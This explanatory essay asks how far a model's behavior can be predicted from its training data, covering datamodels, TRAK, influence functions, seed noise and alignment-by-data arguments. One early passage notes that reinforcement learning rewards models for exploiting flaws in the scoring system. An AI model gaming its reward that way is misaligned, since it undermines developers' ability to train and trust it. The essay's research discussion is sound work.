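# How well model behavior can be predicted from training-set composition

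## What it means to predict behavior from training data

Predicting a model's behavior from its training data means using a description of the examples a neural network learns from to estimate what it will do after training, such as how well it will classify photographs or how often it will refuse a user's request. The question arises for every trained model, from small image classifiers to the large language models behind chat assistants. For language models it is also a safety question, because developers would like to know a model's dispositions (tendencies that show across many situations, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving) before they pay for the training and before anyone relies on the model.

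A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. During pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If the model gave the correct fragment a probability of 25%, the loss on that fragment is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.11.

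Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers may continue the same kind of prediction training on a smaller set of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), train the model on pairs of answers where one is better (preference optimization), or let it write its own answers and reward those that a scoring system rates highly (reinforcement learning). They test the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

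Every training run involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, and researchers have to measure how much the models' behavior differs.

### The claim and its proponents

James Betker (2023) makes the strongest claim that data determines behavior in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a short blog post written after almost a year at OpenAI. He had trained many generative models there and was struck by how similar the results were. He wrote that, with enough weights and training time, nearly every design converges to the same point on the same dataset. In his examples, two quite different network designs for image generators produce the same pictures, and so do two different procedures for generating a picture. He concluded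 that behavior does not depend on the architecture (the layout of the network), the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update to the weights) or the optimizer (the algorithm that makes the updates): "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." In his view, people who refer to ChatGPT or Claude are really referring to a dataset.

Betker reports no measurements, so his claim is an impression, though from an unusually experienced practitioner. His examples all hold the data fixed and change the network, so we can learn little from them about what happens when the data changes.

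In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Roger Dearnaley (2025) applies the same idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He argues that reinforcement learning rewards a model for exploiting any flaw in the scoring system, so training amounts to a search for flaws. Training a model to predict a fixed body of text doesn't create this incentive. If 99% of the behavior in the training set is good and 1% is bad, Dearnaley expects a capable model to behave well about 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in the training set. He writes that "the distribution you train on is the distribution you get", and argues that this reduces alignment to the familiar work of curating a dataset.

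The 99% argument is partly right, because a model reaches its lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and training pushes it toward that match. But the frequencies it learns to match depend on context. If the bad 1% all follows a recognizable kind of opening, the model with the lowest loss will behave badly almost every time it is given that opening and almost never otherwise. Dearnaley allows for this with an exception for prompting, and in a 2026 follow-up, *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, he summed up his earlier post as "progress, not yet solved".

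Others have made similarly strong claims. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data*, describes models as "just matching the dataset" and expects that developers who write the whole dataset will control everything the model experiences, including its values. An undated blog post, *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment*, makes the bluntest claim, that "any single alignment problem can be solved with the appropriate data." The post also claims that training a model on one thing does not cause it to do another, though it acknowledges in a footnote that training is messy and the resulting abilities can be surprising.

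If model behavior can be reliably predicted from training data, alignment becomes largely a matter of choosing data, and developers could inspect a training set and know before training what kind of model it would produce. Otherwise, developers have to train the model first and then test it, and tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of.

### Three claims that come bundled together

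Slogans of this sort combine three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The causal claim is that changing the data changes the behavior. Hardly anyone disputes it, and controlled experiments support it even for dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and post-training weakened the effect without erasing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this work left open whether such effects hold in frontier models and survive their reasoning-focused post-training. Even if the causal claim is secure, it implies only that data is one of several influences on behavior, and it gives no rule for predicting the effect of an untried dataset.

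Betker makes the determination claim that the same data gives the same behavior, whatever the seed or architecture. The difficulty, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) explain in *You Are What You Eat*, is that two networks can perform equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and may then behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Whether real training runs end in such different solutions is an empirical question, and Betker's impression is that they do not. But his impression concerns the pictures that fully trained generators produce, which are the outputs that training constrains most tightly. Dearnaley himself notes that far outside the training set, the data may not define any one correct behavior, making the model's behavior there unpredictable.

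An experiment that Anthropic published in 2026 is consistent with the determination claim only if "the data" covers every stage of training. The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They trained one copy on documents that explained certain cheese preferences (cream cheese over Brie, for instance) by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed those preferences. Because of the earlier documents, the copies came away with different values. Someone who saw only the fine-tuning set could not have told the two models apart.

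The predictability claim is that an observer can tell how a model will behave from the composition of its training set, before the model is trained. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) made this precise for a fixed pool of training examples, a fixed training procedure and one input of interest, such as a single test photograph. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts the trained model's output on that input from which examples in the pool are in the training set. Researchers fit a datamodel to the results of many earlier training runs, so it can predict a model's output before that model is trained, but it requires training other models first.

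When the seed and everything else about training are fixed, the data fully determines the outcome, but there may be no way to predict that outcome without running the training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) explain in *MAGIC* when shortcuts fail. Suppose one training example is given slightly more weight, and the output shifts a little. In a smooth training procedure, doubling that small increase in weight roughly doubles the shift. In a procedure that is not smooth, the output can jump erratically as the weight changes, and no simple formula will predict it. They write that many standard training routines are not smooth, but that it is often possible to construct a smooth variant.

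Model behavior can also be predictable when the training data does not fully determine it. A researcher might forecast the average behavior of models trained on a dataset even though individual runs vary around that average, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing whose house will burn.

### Ways to describe a training set

How well anyone can predict also depends on how they describe the data. The experiments use descriptions at three grains.

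The most detailed description of a training set's composition is a list of the examples in it. Ilyas and colleagues write each training set as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for every example in the pool and a 1 wherever the example is present. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs, the string has 50,000 digits. It records nothing about what the photographs show. This makes the description exact and easy to handle mathematically, but a function fitted on these strings can't account for a photograph from outside the pool.

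Domain proportions are a coarser description of training data. Suppose a pretraining corpus is 70% web pages, 20% code and 10% books. A predictor based on domain proportions uses only those three numbers, so it treats all web pages as interchangeable. But developers also filter out poor text and remove duplicates. The corpus and choices like these together make up a data recipe, and two recipes with identical proportions can contain quite different text.

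The last level of detail is a summary of content, such as "five thousand medical answers, polite in tone, one in ten of them wrong". A person or another model can write such a summary for data that no model has been trained on, so predictions from content can in principle extend to new datasets, while predictions from a string of zeros and ones cannot. But whoever writes the summary must notice the features that matter. A faithful summary of the cheese transcripts would have listed preferences about cheese and mentioned neither affordability nor America.

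All three descriptions assume that the training set exists before training starts. This is true of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on a stored set of answer pairs, but not of reinforcement learning in its usual "online" form. There, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, an update makes the highly rated kind more likely, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. Standard methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, assume that the model comes from fitting a fixed dataset. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes online reinforcement learning as a circular dependency between data and model, and shows that this breaks the assumption. *RL-IF* (2026) traces how, over several rounds, one training example can alter later updates and, through them, the data that the model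 goes on to generate.

In reinforcement learning, no list of training examples exists in advance. A developer can write down the prompts and the scoring rule and could try to predict behavior from those, but two runs with the same prompts and scoring rule but different seeds will train on different text. This limits how widely behavior can be predicted from training data, because reinforcement learning is, according to Dearnaley, the most common current approach to aligning language models. He proposes that developers stop using it for alignment.

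### Error that no knowledge of the data can remove

Where a fixed training set does exist, the seed still puts a limit on prediction, and Ilyas and Engstrom write the limit as an equation. Let $w$ stand for a training set and $f(w)$ for some measured output of a model trained on it, which varies from seed to seed. Let $\hat f(w)$ be the prediction, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote the average over seeds. Then

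$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

The left side is the average squared error of the prediction. The first term on the right is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average output, which a better predictor can bring down to zero. The second term is the irreducible error, the variance of individual runs around their average. Improving the predictor cannot reduce this term because it does not depend on the prediction $\hat f$.

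Suppose a dataset yields one of two equally likely models, one that refuses 60% of a set of requests and one that refuses 64% of the same set. The average is 62%. A prediction of 65% misses the first model by 5 points and the second by 1, so its average squared error is (25 + 1)/2 = 13. Of this, 9 is reducible because the prediction is 3 points from the average, and 4 is irreducible because each model is 2 points from the average. Even the best possible prediction, 62%, has an average squared error of 4.

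Researchers can estimate this noise floor by training repeatedly on the same data and measuring how much the outputs vary. A developer might lower it by changing the training procedure, but not by studying the data more closely. Reducible error, by contrast, includes error from whatever the description of the data leaves out. To someone who sees only domain proportions, two corpora with the same mixture look identical, and any difference between the resulting models looks like noise until a finer description accounts for it.

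If the seed, the order of the data and every other source of chance stay fixed, the irreducible error is zero, and one can ask how a particular model would have turned out on slightly different data. Ilyas and Engstrom built MAGIC, a method based on exact influence calculations, to answer that question. MAGIC applies to variations on a completed run, so a developer with a new dataset and an untried seed still faces random variation between runs.

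### Why a high correlation can mislead

Papers in this field often report success as a correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which is easy to overinterpret. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two move together perfectly and 0 means they show no such relation.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its square is the share of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that the line explains. A correlation of 0.5 means the line explains 25% of the variance, and 0.7 means it explains 49%, so a predictor needs a correlation above 0.7 to account for half of the variance between models.

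Many data-attribution papers instead use the rank (Spearman) correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for models whose true refusal rates are 20, 50 and 90 get a perfect rank correlation but are useless as estimates of the rates. Ilyas and Engstrom ran into this problem with the two earlier methods they tested. They had to rescale the predicted losses, which were the wrong order of magnitude, to plot them on the same graph as the true losses.

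Averaging outputs over training runs also raises correlations. If differences in data contribute 1 unit of variance to an output and differences in seed contribute 3, a perfect predictor of average behavior explains a quarter of the variance among single runs, which is a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the outputs of a hundred models trained on each dataset shrinks the seed's contribution to 0.03, and the same predictor correlates with the averages at about 0.985. Ilyas and colleagues compared their datamodels with averages over 100 networks, which suits their aim of predicting what a training procedure does on average, but someone deploying a single model needs the correlation for single runs.

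### How the range of data changes the share explained

The share of variance explained also has a weakness, as a hypothetical experiment shows. A developer trains models on three data recipes, with two seeds each, and measures the percentage of borderline requests that each model refuses. Later the developer adds a fourth recipe, D, that contains very few examples of refusal.

| Data recipe | First seed | Second seed | Recipe mean |
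|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| B | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 69 |
| D (added later) | 20 | 24 | 22 |

For recipes A, B and C alone, the six models' rates average 65. Their squared deviations from that average are 25, 1, 1, 9, 25 and 9, which add up to 70. Replacing each model's rate with the mean for its recipe leaves only the variation associated with the data. The squared deviations are then 9 for each A model, 1 for each B model and 16 for each C model, which add up to 52. The remaining 18 comes from differences between seeds. Data therefore accounts for 52/70, or 74%, of the variation.

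Even that figure is less reliable than it looks, because with only six models, some of the seed noise ends up in the recipe means. If the recipes had no effect, the same calculation would still give a share of 40% on average, and with normally distributed noise it would give 74% or more about one time in eight.

Adding recipe D lowers the overall mean to 54.25 and raises the total variation to 2,851.5 units. Differences between recipes account for 2,825.5 of those units, or 99%. If a predictor gave the mean of every recipe, its correlation with the individual runs would rise from 0.86 to above 0.99, although its errors on A, B and C would not change. The variation between seeds has not shrunk either, since the two models within each recipe still differ by 2 to 4 points.

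Both percentages are correct, but each applies to a particular set of recipes. Data explains nearly all the variance when a researcher varies it widely, and chance explains more when the researcher compares several sensible versions of the same corpus. A share of variance therefore means little unless it is reported with the range of datasets and the size of the remaining error in the original units. The 99% doesn't help a developer choose between A and B, because the means of those two recipes are 2 points apart and a change of seed moves either of them by 4.

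## Datamodels that predict an image classifier's output

Some image classifiers train in seconds, so researchers can retrain them on hundreds of thousands of training sets and check predictions of their outputs directly. Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Their network trains on half of the 50,000 training photographs in 17 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, and then classifies about 90% of the test photographs correctly. Their headline result is a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual outputs, although this figure is narrower in scope than it seems.

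### Fitting a datamodel

Each datamodel concerns a single photograph, the target. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random half of the training photographs and record the draw as a string of 50,000 zeros and ones.
2. Train a new network on that half.
3. Run the network on the target and record its margin.
4. After 300,000 rounds, fit a regression that predicts the margin from the string.

The team could use the same 300,000 networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test photographs.

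To classify a photograph, the network computes a score for each class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If the margin is positive, the network classifies the photograph correctly. A margin of 1 means that the network gives the correct class about 2.7 times the probability of the most likely wrong class.

Datamodels predict the margin rather than whether the network is right. For over 30% of the test photographs, either every network was right or every network was wrong, but the margin still varied. Using margins improved the predictions of a cruder estimator, which takes the average output of networks trained with a photograph and subtracts the average output of those trained without it. With 100,000 networks, switching from right-or-wrong to margins raised the average rank correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.053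 to 0.213.

The regression itself is a weighted sum. Let $w_i$ be 1 if photograph $i$ is in the training set and 0 if it is not. The predicted margin is

$$\hat f(w)=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{50{,}000}\theta_i w_i$$

and the fitting procedure chooses the weights $\theta_i$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat f(w^{(j)})-f(w^{(j)})\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

where $w^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th training set, $f(w^{(j)})$ is the margin of the network trained on it, and $m$ is the number of networks. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that a target depends on only a few training photographs. The penalty matters a great deal. Without it, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

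In an invented example, the training set has four photographs, of a cat, a dog, a truck and a ship. The target is a photograph of another cat. There are six ways to draw half of the training set.

| Training set | Margin on the target |
|---|---|
| cat, dog | 2 |
| cat, truck | 4 |
| cat, ship | 4 |
| dog, truck | −1 |
| dog, ship | −1 |
| truck, ship | 1 |

With a very small penalty, the regression gives a constant of 1, a weight of +3 for the cat, −2 for the dog and 0 for the other two. The dog's weight is negative because it looks a bit like the target but has a different label. In real datamodels, too, the largest positive weights tend to belong to similar photographs of the same class, and the most negative ones to similar photographs of other classes. For a network trained on all four photographs, the datamodel predicts a margin of 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. Without the cat, it predicts a margin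 of −1, which means the network would misclassify the target.

### What the correlation of 0.99 measures

To test their datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each half, and averaged the networks' margins for each test photograph. Across all photographs and halves, the correlation between the predicted and averaged margins was above 0.99.

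Pooling mixes differences in margin between training sets, which a datamodel should predict, with differences between easy and hard photographs, which exist whatever the training set. Suppose an easy photograph has a margin of 7.5 after training on one half and 8.5 after training on another, and a hard one has margins of −1.5 and −0.5. A predictor that ignores the training set, and answers 8 for the easy photograph and −1 for the hard one, gets a correlation of 0.994 over these four cases. The real datamodels do better than such a predictor. The team also plotted three randomly chosen photographs separately, and the linear relation held within each. But we can't tell from the pooled correlation how much better the datamodels do.

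A comparison in the paper's appendix is more informative. For datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks, the team computed the rank correlation separately for each of the 10,000 test photographs, and the average was 0.32. The outcomes in this comparison appear to be single training runs rather than averages. The mean squared error was 1.382, so a typical prediction missed by more than one unit of margin. Given one run that classifies a photograph correctly and one that doesn't, the datamodel's prediction is higher for the correct run about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

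A correlation of 0.32 could come from a poor datamodel or from a lot of seed noise. Treating it as an ordinary correlation, averaging 100 runs would raise it to about 0.96 if noise were the only problem, and would leave it unchanged if there were no noise. Comparing the datamodel's error with the noise floor would show how much each contributes. Ilyas and colleagues plot the error against the number of networks used for fitting, with the floor as a reference line, but they don't give a number for the floor or the remaining gap.

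Noise causes at least part of the problem. In a later experiment, averaging 20 runs instead of using one reduced the scatter and raised the correlation. The team also notes that retraining on the same data gives networks with similar overall accuracy but very different predictions on individual photographs. This is evidence against the claim that training data determines single outputs, though it could still determine overall measures such as accuracy.

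The training sets in this test are also very similar. Each is a random half of one pool, so any two share about half of their photographs, and each class keeps about 2,500 of its 5,000, give or take 35. The high correlation therefore supports the predictability claim only for average outputs, and only for random halves of a pool on which the researchers have already trained 300,000 networks. Training that many takes 59 days on a single processor, even at 17 seconds per network.

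### Removing chosen photographs

A harder test is to predict what happens when someone removes photographs on purpose, because the resulting training sets don't resemble random halves. The team started from the full CIFAR-10 training set and removed groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs. Some groups had the highest or lowest weights in the target's datamodel, and others came from three rival methods for finding the training examples most relevant to a target. The researchers then retrained 20 networks without each group (10 for the groups from the rival methods) and averaged the change in margin. A linear datamodel predicts this change by adding up the weights of the removed group $R$:

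$$\hat f(\text{all})-\hat f(\text{all except }R)=\sum_{i\in R}\theta_i$$

The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96. For FMoW, a collection of satellite images in 62 land-use categories, it was 0.90.

I find these figures more convincing than the 0.99.

The predictions concern changes, so each photograph serves as its own baseline, and differences between easy and hard photographs can't inflate the correlation. A wide range of effects also raises correlations, and the range here is wide because some groups barely matter and the team chose others for their large predicted effect. But the correlation was even higher within each method of choosing groups.

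The predictions lost some accuracy but still correlated well with the outcomes when the team removed up to a fifth of the training set, and when it retrained a different architecture, ResNet-18, on the reduced sets. Some of what a datamodel captures therefore carries over between architectures, which modestly supports Betker's view.

The team then looked for each target's data support, the smallest set of training photographs whose removal makes networks misclassify the target on average. Trying every subset is infeasible, so the researchers removed the photographs with the largest weights in growing batches, retrained, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. Because the estimates were noisy, they added 20% to each. Retraining without these enlarged sets caused misclassification for 92% of 300 targets, so for those targets the enlarged estimate is an upper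 bound on the size of the data support.

For about half of the targets, removing 250 or fewer photographs, at most half a percent of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction (the paper's introduction gives a figure below 200). For a fifth of the targets, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best rival method had to remove more than 600 to flip as many. Mislabeling photographs was more effective than removing them, as 35 wrong labels on well-chosen photographs flipped the predictions for half of the test set.

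Near-duplicates may be part of the reason. Annotators compared test photographs with the training photographs that had the largest weights. For about 10% of the test set, most annotators judged that a training photograph showed the same scene.

These experiments directly support the causal claim, because the output changed when the networks were retrained without the removed data. They also show how much a coarse description of the data can miss. Removing 40 photographs would barely change the class proportions, but it would change the networks' prediction for the target image.

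### Why a linear function can work, and where it should fail

Training a network involves hundreds of nonlinear updates, so it is surprising that a weighted sum predicts the result. Ilyas and colleagues left open why it does. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gave a partial answer that doesn't depend on the details of the network.

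Let $x_i$ be 1 if photograph $i$ is in the training set and −1 if it is not, with equal chances. Any output, averaged over seeds, then has the form

$$f(x)=c_0+\sum_i c_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}x_i x_j+\cdots$$

The single terms give the average effect of each photograph. The pair terms show how the effect of one photograph depends on whether another is present, and further terms do the same for larger groups. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best linear datamodel consists of the constant and the single terms. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of all the other coefficients.

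Suppose the margin on a target is 4 if the training set contains at least one of two nearly identical cat photographs and 0 if it contains neither. Then $f=3+x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, and the best linear datamodel is $3+x_1+x_2$, with a mean squared error of 1. The datamodel predicts that removing one photograph lowers the margin by 2, but the margin doesn't change as long as the other photograph stays.

Why should such interactions be small in practice? The argument is that a network's output on a test photograph shouldn't change much from one random training set to another. Take a training set, keep each photograph's status (in or out) with probability $\rho$, and redraw it otherwise. Averaged over many such pairs of training sets, the product of the two outputs is a sum of squared coefficients in which a term involving $k$ photographs shrinks by a factor of $\rho^k$. If the outputs remain similar,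 the terms for pairs and larger groups can't be large. With $\bar h(\rho)$ for the average product divided by the average squared output, the bound is

$$\frac{\text{squared coefficients of pairs and larger groups}}{\text{all squared coefficients}}\le\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

If $\bar h(0.1)$ is 0.95, for instance, the left side is at most about 5%.

Saunshi and colleagues estimated the left side for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, using networks trained on random halves of a 10,000-photograph pool. It was below 10% for almost half of the test photographs. The fit was best where networks were confidently right or wrong, and much worse where the average margin was close to zero.

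This measure overstates the quality of the fit because the denominator includes $c_0^2$, the square of the average margin. In the example with two cats, the squared coefficients are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the ratio is 1/12, or about 8%, and the target would count among the good fits. But the variance of the margin between training sets is 3, and the linear datamodel explains only 2 of it, leaving a third unexplained. The poor fit near zero may be partly due to the same effect, since the average margin adds little to the denominator there. The analysis is therefore better at explaining why a linear function comes close to the margin than why it tracks changes in the margin. The removal experiments are stronger evidence that it tracks those changes.

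There are also signs of nonlinearity in the original data. If outputs were exactly linear, the weights would be the same for every size of training set. But Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to 10% subsets sometimes put their largest weights on different photographs than datamodels fitted to 50% subsets did. Their explanation is that a typical picture, such as a plane against a blue sky, has many substitutes in a large training set, so no single photograph matters much. In a small training set the whole group may be missing, and its effect becomes visible.

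Linearity should fail worst where a group of examples affects the output only when enough of them are present. Suppose the training set has ten photographs related to the target, and the network classifies the target correctly if it trains on at least six of them. Removing any one of the ten changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero, but removing five makes the network misclassify the target. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for thresholds of this kind, the effect of removing a group can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. The proof assumes that each training set contains, on average, more than half of the pool.

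Using margins may have helped the datamodels avoid this problem. Suppose the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of related photographs grows. Near the top the curve is flat, so losing one photograph barely changes the probability. The logarithm of the odds, however, rises in a straight line with the number of photographs, so the effects of individual photographs on it add up exactly. The margin is similar to the log odds, but it compares the correct class with the strongest wrong class instead of all wrong classes together. The problem may still arise when predicting a probability or a yes-or-no outcome.

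### TRAK, a cheaper successor

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is infeasible for larger models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimated comparable weights from a handful of trained networks.

Small changes in a network's weights change its output roughly in proportion. TRAK can therefore replace the network with a logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. The inputs to this regression are gradients, which list how strongly the output responds to each weight. Gradients can have millions of entries, so TRAK compresses them with a random projection. It then averages the estimates over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, to smooth out differences between seeds. Finally, it sets the smallest scores to zero.

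To compare methods, they introduced the linear datamodeling score. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five networks on each, and averaged the five outputs on a target. The score is the rank correlation between these averages and the predictions, where the prediction for each half is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho_{\text{rank}}\Big(\bar f(S_j),\ \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big)\quad\text{over } j=1,\dots,100$$

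They computed it separately for each of 2,000 targets and averaged the results, so differences between easy and hard targets can't inflate it. In tests on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model, TRAK was nearly as accurate as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

An average of five networks still contains seed noise, so a low score can reflect noisy training as well as a bad method.

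TRAK adds up individual scores, as a linear datamodel does, so it has the same problem with near-duplicates. *GRASP* (2026) describes additive prediction as brittle when a pretraining corpus contains duplicates and clusters of related documents. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests datamodels that include interactions between groups of examples. Reducing these datamodels to one score per example discarded predictive information.

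## Influence functions and the effect of removing examples

An influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. It uses calculus instead of retraining, so it needs only one trained network, while fitting a datamodel takes thousands. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation affects an estimate. It works well for simple models, but researchers have disagreed for years about whether the estimates for neural networks match the results of retraining. A method from 2025 matches those results almost exactly, but only under strict conditions.

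### From a small extra weight to a removed example

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Suppose it reaches the minimum, $\hat\theta$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the influence of one example $z$ by giving it a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training then minimizes $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the slope is zero:

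$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, shows how the minimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how quickly the slope of $R$ changes as the weights move. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the strength and direction of the example's pull on the weights. The weights move less in response when $R$ curves more sharply.

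The last step multiplies the movement of the weights by the gradient of the output of interest, $\phi$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing it means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The predicted change in the output is this derivative times $-1/n$. For a group of examples, the predicted change is the sum of the predicted changes for each example.

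The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is an easy test case. It is the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ over the five numbers, so finding it is like training a model with one parameter. The minimum is at 4. There, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so the minimum moves by 6 per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 means $\epsilon=-1/5$, so the predicted change is −1.2, from 4 to 2.8. The actual mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5.

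The estimate has the right direction but is a fifth too small, because the formula uses the curvature with all five numbers present. Removing the 10 lowers the curvature to 0.8, so the mean actually moves by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

### Rescaling the estimate

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds this correction into the estimate by calculating each example's shift with the curvature that would remain without that example. In logistic regression and similar models, this amounts to multiplying the ordinary estimate by $1/(1-h_i)$, where the leverage $h_i$ is the example's share of the curvature. The 10 has a leverage of 1/5, so the factor is 1.25 and the rescaled estimate is exactly −1.5.

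The correction treats each example separately, so it can still be inaccurate for groups. Removing both the 4 and the 10 lowers the mean to 2, but the rescaled prediction stays at 2.5 because the 4 equals the old mean and so has an estimated influence of zero. In fact, removing the 4 matters because the loss of the 10 shifts the mean more when there are fewer numbers left. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that such interactions stay small when the gradients and curvatures of different examples point in nearly perpendicular directions. This is plausible for a model with thousands of weights, but it can't happen for a mean because it has only one parameter.

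They tested the method on logistic regression classifiers for images, text and sound. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, either at random or in clusters of similar examples, and refitted the model each time. The rescaled predictions were close to the true changes in nearly every case, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. The shortfall was largest when the model had about as many weights as training examples, or more.

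This bias matters to anyone who uses influence functions to find harmful data. In one experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins planted a mislabeled photograph in the training set, and the ordinary estimate understated the photograph's effect on the model. But logistic regression is an easy case, because its loss has a single minimum that refitting always finds.

### Why neural networks are harder

A neural network usually has many minima, and training often stops before it reaches any of them. The Hessian is enormous, since it has one entry for every pair of weights. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its product with a vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

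They checked the estimates on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by removing single training images and retraining. For logistic regression, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between the two was 0.86. This result covers only the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit. The retraining also continued from the trained weights rather than from scratch, so the network was unlikely to reach a different minimum.

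Koh and Liang warned that influence functions depend on the model not changing much. They left open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital. Such an estimate is more useful than the effect of a single example for predicting behavior from training-set composition.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran similar tests on several architectures and found that larger networks generally gave worse results. For the MNIST test digit with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the small network but 0.22 with ResNet-50, which is far deeper. The decline with size was not uniform, since a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 still reached 0.63. Training settings also mattered. On a tiny network that classified iris flowers, adding weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the rank correlation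 from 0.51 to 0.97.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs that Basu and colleagues tried. But this result is hard to interpret because the retrained models were a poor standard of comparison. When the team trained the original model for two more passes over the data, with nothing removed, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training photographs.

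Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Treating a curve as a straight line and approximating the Hessian both introduce errors, but these were small. Most of the gap came from differences between the situation that the formula describes and actual retraining:

- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones.
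- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add artificial curvature, called damping, which holds the weights near their trained values.
- If the original network had not finished training, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The estimates instead approximate a quantity that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it means adjusting the trained network to do worse on the removed example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three measures of the effect of removing one random MNIST image.

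| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

For a developer who wants to predict how a model would turn out on different data, the relevant correlations are those in the first column, and they are close to zero. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples. That is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but the PBRF doesn't help predict how a new model would behave.

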